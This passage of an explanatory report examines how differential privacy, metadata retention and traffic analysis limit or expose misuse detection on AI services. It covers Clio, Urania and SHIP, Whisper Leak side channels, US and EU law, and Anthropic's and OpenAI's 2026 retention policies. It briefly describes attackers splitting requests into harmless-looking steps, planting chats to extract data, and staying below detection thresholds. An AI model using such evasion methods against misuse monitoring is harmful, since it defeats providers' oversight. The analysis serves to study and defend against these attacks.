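Fake accounts can also defeat minimum group sizes by making a group look bigger than it is. Cheu and colleagues say these minimums are suitable only where users trust the operator not to add fake devices, which is partly why Google relies on noise. Readers can also work out a withheld figure by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one conversation missing from the published figures must show high frustration.

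Anthropic's abuse team runs Clio without the minimums, so it sees more about individuals. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say, Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. One request for help with a weapon would probably be grouped with thousands of chemistry questions. To catch it, a provider needs a classifier that checks each conversation separately and someone with permission to open the ones it flags.

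## How much does differential privacy hide from an overseer?

Differential privacy hides lone offenders by definition, whereas a minimum group size hides them as a side effect. The definition also sets an exact limit on how much misuse an overseer can detect from published figures.

### The definition and the noise

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, imagined a trusted server that holds sensitive records and adds random noise to every answer it gives. The formula for the e^ε limit compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. A program M that publishes results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

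Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The usual way to meet this limit for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number to the true answer. The number is drawn from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count of accounts in which each record is one account, Δ is 1.

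Suppose 120 accounts sent more than 10,000 requests yesterday. With ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. With ε at 0.1, that margin grows to 30. With ε at 1, a published count of 125 is 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 121 as if it is 120, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

### The most a detector can achieve

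Suppose an overseer sees only the published result and raises an alarm whenever it falls in some set S, such as all totals above 126. The false positive rate, a, is the probability of an alarm when the malicious account is absent from the data. The definition then limits the probability of an alarm when the account is present:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × a

With ε at 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the overseer will catch a single malicious account at most 0.27% of the time. This limit applies to every possible test of the published result, even if the overseer already knows everyone else's data.

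For a group of k accounts, the definition applies once for each account, so the limit becomes e^(kε) × a. The table uses the same ε and false positive rate. Its last column shows how often an overseer would catch the group from a count of suspicious accounts with Laplace noise added, if the overseer knew exactly what the count would be without the group.

| Malicious accounts | Limit on the detection rate | Detection rate from a Laplace count |
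|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | None (the formula gives 110%) | 77% |
| 10 | None | 99% |

On a real service, ordinary variation in the count would probably hide ten accounts even without any noise. The noise does almost nothing to hide a campaign as large as the one OpenAI saw in July 2026, whose 4,000 accounts are about 2,800 times the noise's standard deviation. If such a campaign can't be seen in a published total, it is because of the other traffic in that total.

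The limit also restricts what an alarm can reveal about one account. In the earlier example of 100 million accounts, each alarm raised the odds that an account was malicious by a factor of 90. An alarm based on a published count with ε at 1 can raise them by a factor of at most 2.7. A factor of 90 would require an ε of at least 4.5.

### One request or one user

Everything above assumes that each record covers a whole account. In *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) distinguish event-level privacy, which hides one event, from user-level privacy, which hides a person's entire history. Their example is a website where people check whether they have swine flu symptoms. Most people would visit about once, so hiding one visit nearly hides the person. They point out that hiding one event doesn't do this for users of a search engine, and the same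 is true for users of an AI service.

Suppose a provider publishes its total number of requests with ε set to 1 for each request. The noise is small, with a standard deviation of 1.4 requests, but the formula no longer limits detection of an account that sends only seven requests. To protect whole accounts, the provider would have to cap the number of requests it counts from each one. With a cap of 1,000 a day, the noise must be large enough to hide 1,000 requests, so its standard deviation rises to about 1,400.

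The limit on each account also hides misuse directly. If a thief sends 61,000 requests through a stolen key, the number Sysdig saw in three hours in 2024, the key adds at most 1,000 to the day's total. A company's choice of ε therefore means little to users or overseers unless the company also says what one record covers.

### Noise at the centre or on each device

A Laplace count requires someone to hold the exact data before adding noise. People who don't trust the company with it can have their devices add noise before sending anything.

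Social scientists have long used a method of this kind, called randomised response, to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Suppose 100 million phones each run an AI model, and an overseer wants to know how many people used it for a certain purpose today. With ε at 1, each phone reports the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. Any one report is deniable, but the overseer can work backwards from the total:

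1. If nobody had used the model for that purpose, about 26.9 million phones would still report "yes" by chance.
2. Each true "yes" raises the expected total by 0.46, which is 0.73 minus 0.27.
3. If 27.36 million phones report "yes", the estimate is 0.46 million divided by 0.46, or about one million people.

The drawback is that 100 million separate pieces of noise add up, giving the estimate a standard deviation of about 9,600, compared with 1.4 when noise is added once at the centre. A campaign of 4,000 accounts would raise the estimate by only 0.4 standard deviations. Raising it by three would take about 29,000 accounts.

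Smaller groups help here too, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of phones. In a group of one million phones, the standard deviation is about 960, so a campaign whose 4,000 accounts all fell in that group would raise the estimate by more than four standard deviations. Anyone who controls many phones can also distort the estimate by sending false reports, which look like ordinary noise.

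A company that hosts a model already has its customers' metadata, so adding noise on customers' devices would protect them mainly if the company stopped collecting the exact metadata. Google's sealed computers offer the accuracy of adding noise centrally without giving the company's staff the exact data.

### What repeated release costs

An overseer needs new figures regularly. Most industrial uses of differential privacy also repeatedly collect and total users' data, often daily, according to *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024). Each release reveals a little more about the same people, and in the simplest calculation the epsilons of all the releases add up. If a daily count has an ε of 1, the total ε for someone who used the service every day could reach 365 by the end of a year.

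To keep the total at 1, the company has to divide it among the releases. The table shows the result for a count of accounts in which the same people can appear in every release.

| Releases in a year | ε for each release | Standard deviation of the noise | Campaign of 4,000 accounts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 17 | 236 |
| 365 | 0.0027 | 516 | 7.7 |
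| 8,760 (hourly) | 0.00011 | 12,400 | 0.3 |

With hourly figures, an overseer could respond sooner but would no longer see the campaign.

A looser form of the guarantee allows repeated release with less noise. It adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side of the definition, so that very unlikely results can break the e^ε limit. With δ at one in a billion, a tighter calculation cuts the noise in the hourly figures to about 1,700, and the campaign rises to 2.3 standard deviations. But δ has to be very small. *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) describes a "catastrophe mechanism" that publishes the raw data of one person chosen at random from n, yet satisfies the looser definition with ε at zero and δ at 1/n.

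A provider can protect running totals with less noise. Suppose it publishes the number of flagged requests so far and updates it every minute for two years, or about a million times. One request changes every later total, so if the provider added fresh noise to each total, that noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 million. Dwork and colleagues and another group independently proposed counting requests in blocks of one minute, two minutes, four minutes and so on, and adding noise to each block's count once. The total after 13 minutes is then the sum of an eight-minute block, a four-minute block and a one-minute block. Each request falls in only 21 blocks and no total needs more than 20, so the noise in each total has a standard deviation of at most about 130.

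In 2010, nobody knew whether a better method existed. Harrison and Leeman proved in November 2026 that, under the original definition, no method's error can grow more slowly than this one's as the number of updates increases, even if the method is given all the data in advance.

These running totals protect single requests. Dwork and colleagues found that when the totals must protect all of a user's requests, accuracy gets worse the more often a figure rises and the more it rises each time. This is a problem for an overseer, who is looking for sharp rises.

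Their paper also describes an approach that needs less noise for figures that seldom change. The program repeats the last published value until a noisy comparison suggests that the true value has moved by more than a set amount. The noise depends mainly on how many changes the designers allow, so months without a change add little. This would suit an alarm that rarely goes off, but the program stops after the allowed number of changes. On an AI service, a few model releases and school holidays could use up those changes before an attack began.

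Dwork and colleagues also wanted to protect people if someone seized the server, for example with a subpoena. In a "pan-private" system, both the stored data and the published figures are differentially private. An AI provider that stored its usage records this way could not trace an alarm to an account.

### How new misuse stays out of the list

A category's name can expose a person, however much noise is added to its count. If only one person has ever asked for help forging a particular diving certificate, the label "forged diving certificates" reveals that someone did so. A program that finds categories in the data therefore adds noise to each count and publishes only the labels whose noisy counts pass a threshold.

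*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this threshold. With ε at 1, δ at one in a billion and one label per conversation, the noisy count must exceed 20. If each conversation can supply five labels, the threshold rises to 101 because one person can affect more counts.

These thresholds delay an overseer's first sight of new misuse. Suppose a new kind of fraud starts with one conversation a day and doubles every week:

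| Data behind each day's list | Threshold | When the label is likely to appear | Conversations a day by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations, one label each | 20 | Week 5 | 32 |
| All conversations, five labels each | 101 | Week 7 | 128 |
| One conversation in 1,000, one label each | 20 | Week 15 | About 33,000 |

The delays would be longer if the provider had to divide one ε among all the daily lists. Misuse that stays below the threshold might never appear. A provider that knows what to look for can avoid the threshold by putting the label on a fixed list and publishing a noisy count for it every day, even when the true count is zero.

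### Finding network attacks through the noise

*Differentially-Private Network Trace Analysis* (McSherry and Mahajan, 2010) repeated several published analyses under differential privacy to find out how much noise real security work can tolerate. The analyst sent questions to PINQ, a program that held the raw traffic, returned noisy answers and tracked the total ε. In one example, 120 computers had sent more than 1,024 bytes to web servers, and PINQ returned 121 with ε at 0.1.

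Three of the analyses look for unusual or malicious traffic:

| Analysis | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual traffic across a network | Error of 0.17% | Almost no visible error | Almost no visible error |
| Suspected worm payloads found, out of 29 | 7 | 24 | 29 |
| False matches among the top 20 pairs of linked connections | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The first analysis used an earlier method by Lakhina and colleagues, based on traffic volumes instead of entropy. It did well because the packet counts were large. The data covered 15.7 billion packets on more than 400 links in a week, an average of at most about 58,000 per link in each 15-minute interval, and noise with a standard deviation of 14 hardly changes a count of that size.

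To find worms, the researchers looked for identical packet contents that many computers had sent to many others. The contents they missed at stronger privacy levels tended to appear in fairly few packets, but those packets involved unusually many computers for their number. A new worm could easily look like that early in its spread, when a warning would be most useful.

The last analysis looks for "stepping stones", computers an intruder passes through to hide where an attack comes from. It matches connections that repeatedly become active within 40 milliseconds of each other, much as SynchroTrap matched accounts that acted at the same times. With ε at 0.1, nearly all the matches were false. An overseer who tried to link AI accounts from noisy timing data might have the same problem, because a match between two accounts depends on only a few events.

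PINQ protected individual packets, which requires less noise than protecting whole computers. To hide a computer that could send 10,000 packets in the week, with ε at 0.1, it would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 141,000 packets, more than twice the average count in the traffic analysis. McSherry and Mahajan acknowledge that they had not tested protection for whole computers and expected it to reduce accuracy.

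An analyst can split a total by country without using more ε than a single count would, because each packet belongs to only one country. But if the analyst then asks about the same packets by hour and by software, the epsilons add up, so an investigation can use up its allowance before it finds the cause of a spike.

### Noisy summaries of conversations

Urania, designed by Liu and colleagues, applies differential privacy to the kind of summaries that Clio produces. It groups conversations with a noisy version of k-means and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

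The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio. They measured how much the topics in the two sets of summaries overlapped. The first column gives the sum of the epsilons for all the steps.

| Total ε | Name of the setting | Topic overlap with the Clio-like system |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | No privacy | 0.907 |
| 17 | Very low privacy | 0.723 |
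| 14 | Low privacy | 0.461 |
| 8 | Medium privacy | 0.271 |
| 5 | High privacy | 0.078 |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the private settings to about 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but small topics are the most likely to have done so, and misuse is usually a small topic. Even the "high privacy" setting is weak by the usual standards. McSherry and Mahajan call privacy strong when ε is 0.1 or less and weak when it is 10 or more. With ε at 5, the earlier formula allows an overseer to detect one conversation 15% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The guarantee also covers only single conversations, not all of a user's conversations together.

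A language model that compared the summaries preferred Urania's in 62 to 70% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with some of the examples. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-like system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An abuse team could do very little with a label that broad. In a separate test, the model gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5, so its preference may not mean much.

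Liu and colleagues also tested privacy on sets of about 100 invented conversations. Half the sets included one conversation about a sensitive medical matter, and a simple detector was used to identify those sets from the summaries. Its AUROC was 0.58 for the Clio-like system and 0.53 for Urania, even though ε was 21. The small gap is better evidence that this attack is weak than that Clio is safe, since CLIOPATRA extracted far more by planting chats.

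A newer system gets much more out of the same ε. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, start from the questions that analysts want to answer, such as which tasks people bring to a chatbot and what format they ask for. SHIP then works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the questions into a list of attributes, such as task or subject.
2. For each attribute, the program finds categories and subcategories in the conversations and keeps those that pass a noisy threshold. A model then suggests other categories that are likely to exist, based on its general knowledge.
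3. The program publishes an artificial table of conversations whose statistics resemble those of the real ones, with noise.

In a test, another model answered factual questions using only what each system had published. On WildChat, with ε at 1, it answered 63.0% correctly from SHIP's table, 45.3% from the best rival's output and 6.0% from Urania's. The comparison puts Urania at a disadvantage because its designers built it for open-ended exploration rather than a fixed set of questions. The correct answers also came from a three-level set of categories like SHIP's, which Chen and colleagues say may have helped SHIP. SHIP scored lower with weaker privacy (53.3% with ε at 5 and 58.7% with ε at 10), so differences of a few points probably mean little.

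The model's suggestions could help an abuse team. A language model can predict that people will ask for phishing emails, so "Phishing emails" could be in the table from the first day without having to pass a threshold. A kind of misuse that nobody has imagined would still have to become common before it appeared there. Chen and colleagues did not test whether SHIP can reveal patterns that analysts haven't asked about.

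SHIP's published table of which topics came up in each conversation, and in what order, also missed the longer sequences and contained too many short ones, even with ε at 10. A particular sequence of six topics is nearly always rare, even if each topic is common. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign divided their attack into steps that looked harmless individually, so the sequence of steps would have been the most useful evidence.

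### Protecting everyone except the offenders

Ordinary differential privacy gives a spammer the same protection as everyone else. In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) asked whether an agency could search a network of contacts for terrorists or infected people while guaranteeing privacy only to everyone else in it. The agency can see all the contacts, but it has to investigate a person to learn whether they are a target, and it can carry out only a limited number of investigations.

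The search begins with one known target:

1. The agency investigates the contacts of every target it has found, and then the contacts of any new targets among them, until none are left. This step needs no noise, because it finds the whole connected group of targets whatever contacts the innocent people have.
2. It then scores everyone else by how many contacts they share with the known targets, and adds Laplace noise to each score.
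3. It investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds another target, and returns to the first step.

The total privacy loss depends on how many separate groups the agency finds, not on how many people it investigates. If it finds k groups, the loss is (k − 1) × ε.

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of about 236,000 film actors, with an ε of 0.05 for each new group. They simulated the targets, so the results show how the method performs on different patterns, not how well it would find real terrorists. When most of the targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search, and its e^ε factor levelled off at about 1.17. The private search fell further behind when the targets were in several medium-sized groups. When they were scattered in small groups, both searches used most of their investigations on innocent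 people and found few targets. The factor stayed below 2 throughout, but would have passed it at the fifteenth group.

An AI provider could add the same protection when it searches for accounts that share a card or address with a known offender. The search would work best against one large network of linked accounts.

The guarantee protects innocent customers' links only from someone who sees which accounts the provider has closed. The provider can still see those links itself and investigate innocent customers, which might mean reading their conversations. Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency could satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε at zero, by investigating the entire population, because it would never need to look at anyone's contacts.

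## Does leaving content unread protect people's privacy?

A list of someone's contacts can be sensitive even if nobody listens to their conversations. The best-known measurements of what such records reveal come from telephone data.

### What telephone records gave away

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' call records in bulk. American law made such records easier to obtain than conversations, partly on the assumption that they revealed little. The Stanford computer scientists Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell tested that assumption in a 2016 study. According to *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (Akpan, 2016), their app collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls and texts from 823 volunteers. The logs covered 251,788 calls and about 1.2 million texts.

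The researchers first tested whether someone could identify a phone number's owner from the number alone. Using Facebook, Yelp and Google Places, they matched 32% of a random sample of numbers to a person or business. A $19.95 public records service and 70 minutes of Google searches raised the share to 82%.

Once the researchers had the names, they could infer private facts. One volunteer had calls with a cardiology group, a drugstore and a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this volunteer had an irregular heartbeat and later confirmed it. They also confirmed that another volunteer had bought a rifle. A third had a long early-morning call with her sister, then two days later made several calls to a clinic run by Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception and abortions.

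These examples show that such guesses can be right, but not how often. But the researchers did report 80% accuracy in identifying romantic partners from call volume. The records also exposed people whom nobody suspected. The NSA could start with one suspect and examine that person's contacts and their contacts, which the researchers estimated at about 25,000 people.

An AI provider's usage records have no equivalent of the list of numbers on a phone bill, because every request goes to the provider. An AI agent's log is closer to a phone bill because it shows the addresses the agent contacted. If an agent contacts a pharmacy, a clinic and an insurer in one afternoon, the addresses alone suggest that its owner has a health problem.

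### How few places identify a person

Removing names doesn't necessarily make records anonymous. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) studied 15 months of phone location data for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four records were enough to single out 95% of the people, so someone who knew four places a person had been, and when, could usually find the rest of that person's movements in the data.

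Making the records less precise helped little. The share of people who could be singled out fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that rule, about 75% of people could still be singled out in data ten times coarser, and about 60% in data 100 times coarser.

The share of people who can be identified depends on the population. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points identified nearly 75% of frequent callers in Shenzhen, China. AI providers estimate location from network addresses, which is usually much less precise than using antennas. But someone who uses a chatbot at home, at work and on holiday still leaves a record of times and places.

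### Topics that show through encryption

Anyone who carries a user's traffic, such as an internet provider or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi, can collect metadata too. They can't read an encrypted chat, but they can see the size and timing of its packets.

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as it writes. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its length or when it arrives, and both vary with what the model is writing. Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that timing could reveal a conversation's topic.

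*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models for Microsoft. The researchers asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained programs to tell the two groups apart using encrypted traffic. They scored the programs by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100% when a detector catches every target conversation without a false alarm. They also projected how the programs would perform if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic.

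| Model | Score | Share of alarms that would be correct, when catching 10% of target conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 98.6% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 4.0% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% |

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) concludes that a government could "reliably identify" people who ask about a sensitive subject. For 17 of the 28 models, the projection showed the program catching 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

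That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The projections imply that each test included only about 2,340 unrelated questions, and one false alarm among them would have cut a 100% figure in the last column to 2.3%. A program that wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 would have a 63% chance of passing such a test with no mistakes, yet only about 5% of its alarms on real traffic would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. The study does show convincingly that the traffic carries information about the topic, and an eavesdropper who saw many conversations from one person could combine them.

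The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. In one test on a Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical. That is plausible for rare topics, because few of the alarms would be correct for Claude 3 Haiku at a similar score. McDonald and Bar Or still call the protection partial. Sending fake packets also helped, but it doubled or tripled the traffic.

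Later work has extended the method to other targets. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From encrypted traffic alone, their program identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt, such as mathematics or code, with 76.7% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 10% and 17% of the time. When teams of AI agents worked on one of ten kinds of task, the program identified the task with up to 90.7% accuracy. However, the models were small and open, there were only ten prompts of each type, and the program chose from a list of all the possible answers.

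### When the choice of model is a clue

Usage logs can reveal topics as well. Some services use a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. The log records which model answered, so this piece of metadata is derived from the content of the request.

Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, ran the open-source router RouteLLM on public chats. Medical requests reached the expensive model 31 percentage points less often than other requests of similar length. Chen then tried to separate users who often asked medical questions from those who never did. Twenty routing decisions gave an AUROC of 0.71, below Chen's preset target of 0.75. Chen treats the result as exploratory because the medical labels weren't accurate enough.

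If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, an employer who wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would catch only about 6% of those who often ask medical questions. A router that sorted requests by subject did much better, with an AUROC of 0.92, though Chen calls that an upper estimate. Under the same assumptions, the employer would then catch about 37%.

At least six of the eleven systems that Chen surveyed can record who called which model even when content logging is off. In an organisation that uses OpenRouter, every member can see which models their colleagues used, when, and at what cost. An employee who knows that the company doesn't log prompts may not expect this.

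### One detector, two uses

McDonald and Bar Or's program looked for questions about money laundering, which might seem suspicious to a financial investigator but could also come from a law student preparing for an exam. Microsoft warns that the same kind of program, trained on different examples, could look for people asking about protests, elections or banned books. Someone could therefore use the same traffic that helps an overseer find misuse to find dissidents or patients.

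Metadata that helps detect misuse can also reveal people's private lives, but how much it reveals depends on the kind of metadata. A payment card shared by 500 accounts is strong evidence of coordination and reveals little about anyone's health. Locations, hours of use and an agent's contacts reveal much more about ordinary life, and an overseer would also use them to find a stolen account. A provider that wants to protect privacy should therefore ask what each field reveals about innocent people.

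According to *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, the claim that metadata makes surveillance less invasive is at least partly flawed, because machine learning programs are good at extracting sensitive facts from patterns. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers tools for finding unauthorised AI agents on office computers, similarly warns that analysing encrypted traffic comes "uncomfortably close to the content" that these tools should leave alone.

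A promise not to read content doesn't cover what the company infers from metadata, how long it keeps the records or who else can demand them.

### How the law treats metadata

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. It matters when the police want an AI company's records or when a law would force the company to examine them, but it doesn't stop the company from examining them on its own initiative.

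In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, since they give those numbers to the telephone company. It had ruled similarly on bank records three years earlier. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine. Content has had stronger protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court protected emails stored by a provider.

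The Court made an exception for some metadata in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of the phone masts a suspect's phone had used. It held that obtaining these records was a search because they provided an "intimate window into a person's life". It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to ask Google for the locations of every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during one hour. Google first supplied anonymised data, then gave the police three people's names after they had narrowed the list. The government argued that obtaining location data for such a short period wasn't a search. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, but it did not ban these warrants (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

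*Chatrie* repeats *Carpenter*'s contrast between location data and "telephone numbers and bank records". AI metadata could fall on either side. Payment records and token counts look more like bank records, while months of network addresses could show where someone lives and works. The case for protecting stored prompts is probably the strongest, because the Court compared location histories to emails and documents that people reasonably regard as their own.

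European law distinguishes less sharply between content and metadata. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of both. It requires communications companies to erase or anonymise traffic data, such as the time and destination of a call, once they no longer need it to carry the communication, with some exceptions, including billing. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that required these companies to keep such data for at least six months. The court reasoned partly that the data, taken together, could reveal a great deal about people's private lives.

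These rules probably apply to a user's internet provider rather than to a chatbot company, since a chatbot doesn't carry messages between people. The General Data Protection Regulation applies more widely, because it covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include metadata. It forbids companies to keep this information longer than its purpose requires. A provider may have a good reason to keep login records for security, but it has to be able to justify how long it keeps them.

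### Should governments require monitoring?

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) considers two American models for a duty to monitor AI use. One is the rule that online services must report child sexual abuse material they find but don't have to search for it. Courts have upheld this rule partly because it doesn't require searches, since a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent. An AI company under a similar rule could avoid having to report misuse by not searching for it, or by moving its models onto customers' devices.

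Banks have a stricter duty to keep records of customers and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that duty in 1974, noting that the government still needed legal process to see the records. A law requiring AI companies to keep metadata would be similar, and might survive a legal challenge more easily than one requiring them to scan prompts. But it would create a large store of revealing data about people who had done nothing wrong, and *Chatrie* has made it harder to predict how courts would treat such a store.

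De Mello Barreto thinks monitoring may be justified for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Possible safeguards include scanning only for defined dangers, deleting data after a set period and barring the police from using it to investigate lesser crimes. Metadata alone is poorly suited to such scanning, because looking for a defined danger means reading the request.

### What it costs to keep less

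A provider can reduce what its metadata reveals by deleting it sooner, making it coarser or adding it up early.

Keeping records only briefly limits what a thief, an employer or a court can obtain later, but the period has to be very short to prevent some inferences. The Stanford researchers found medical conditions and gun ownership in only a few months of records (Web Policy, *MetaPhone*, 2014), and Chen's method needs 20 requests, which a busy user might send in a day. Metadata is also often kept longer than content. By default, LiteLLM, a program that companies use to manage access to AI models, never deletes its spending logs.

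For detection, the cost depends on the method. CUSUM needs only a running total and a baseline for each key, so a provider could delete the individual requests every night and still notice a lasting rise. Linking accounts needs a longer memory. Suppose two accounts in a campaign use the same address at random about once every 20 days, and the provider links them after two matches:

| Records kept for | Chance of seeing at least two matches |
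|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% |
| 30 days | 44% |
| 90 days | 94% |

Coarsening data harms some detectors much more than others. In the Géant test, merging 2,048 neighbouring network addresses into one hardly affected the entropy method. It would do far more damage to a search for linked accounts. If 50 fraudulent accounts share an address with one honest customer, they make up 98% of its users. Merging that address with 2,047 others that have one honest customer each would cut their share to 2.4%.

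**Early aggregation** means keeping, for example, each account's daily total and deleting the records of individual requests. A daily total can reveal a thief who runs up a huge bill on a stolen API key, though perhaps hours late. It can't show that 200 accounts start and stop at the same times. Totals for the whole service expose individuals least, especially if differential privacy adds noise to them, but they can't identify any offender.

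A provider could combine these measures by keeping detailed records for a few weeks, rough baselines for longer, and full histories only for accounts already flagged. It would keep much of its ability to catch stolen keys and busy campaigns, but would lose the early history of anything it recognised late. If WhatsApp reported a scammer's account two months after the scam began, the provider could still close that account but might no longer be able to tell which others had shared its address.

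## Why did AI companies decide in 2026 that metadata was not enough?

Until 2026, AI providers usually kept only metadata and the results of safety classifiers for businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic and OpenAI then decided this was not enough to protect their most capable models, and each built a system that stores conversations so that machines can search them for misuse. At first, the two companies disagreed about who should hold the conversations.

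### The 30-day rule

By April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how a different retention policy could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The new retention policy took effect on 9 June and covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and Anthropic offered it more widely.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required customers to accept 30 days of storage for every prompt and response if they wanted to use these models. Anthropic held the data of customers who bought from it directly, while data from Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud customers stayed with the cloud company. Anthropic already stored conversations on consumer plans, so the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). These organisations could turn on storage for one workspace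 and keep ZDR in the others.

A small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic could open a conversation if the company's systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. The reviewers' software prevented copying and downloading, and it logged every access in a record they couldn't alter. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic changed "potential serious harm" to "potential harm" and no longer mentioned the block on copying. Its practice may not have changed, but the difference between harm and serious harm matters to a hospital or a law firm.

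Regulated businesses objected most. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its customers, amend contracts and audit that company. It may also hold material that only certain people may read, such as privileged legal documents. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates the General Data Protection Regulation. This overstates the law, since the regulation covers only personal data and allows storage for a legitimate purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* is probably closer in calling storage by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the regulation.

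Other businesses were angry too. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser who said that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. He spoke anonymously because his company works closely with Anthropic. One person's impression can't show how many customers left, but Forlini also describes a wider interest in open models that businesses run themselves. Anthropic would receive no usage records from a customer who switched to one, so the rule could reduce the company's ability to detect misuse, which it was meant to improve.

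Anthropic had predicted in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered the rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

### Two announcements in two weeks

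On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). The company promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) and to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. The *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web. OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by Convective, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI.

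Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September, the day it released Claude Fable 5.1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system (EFS) in which customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported its release on 23 November. The release was a public beta and did not yet include customers of Microsoft's Foundry service, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Customers without EFS still had to accept the 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly exempted them.

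In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary ZDR, so for nearly three months some of the customers affected by the rule could use these models without the storage that Anthropic had called essential. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known businesses posed little risk, or that losing them would cost too much. Either way, the exception weakens the claim that stored conversations are essential for every customer.

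### What a check on one request misses

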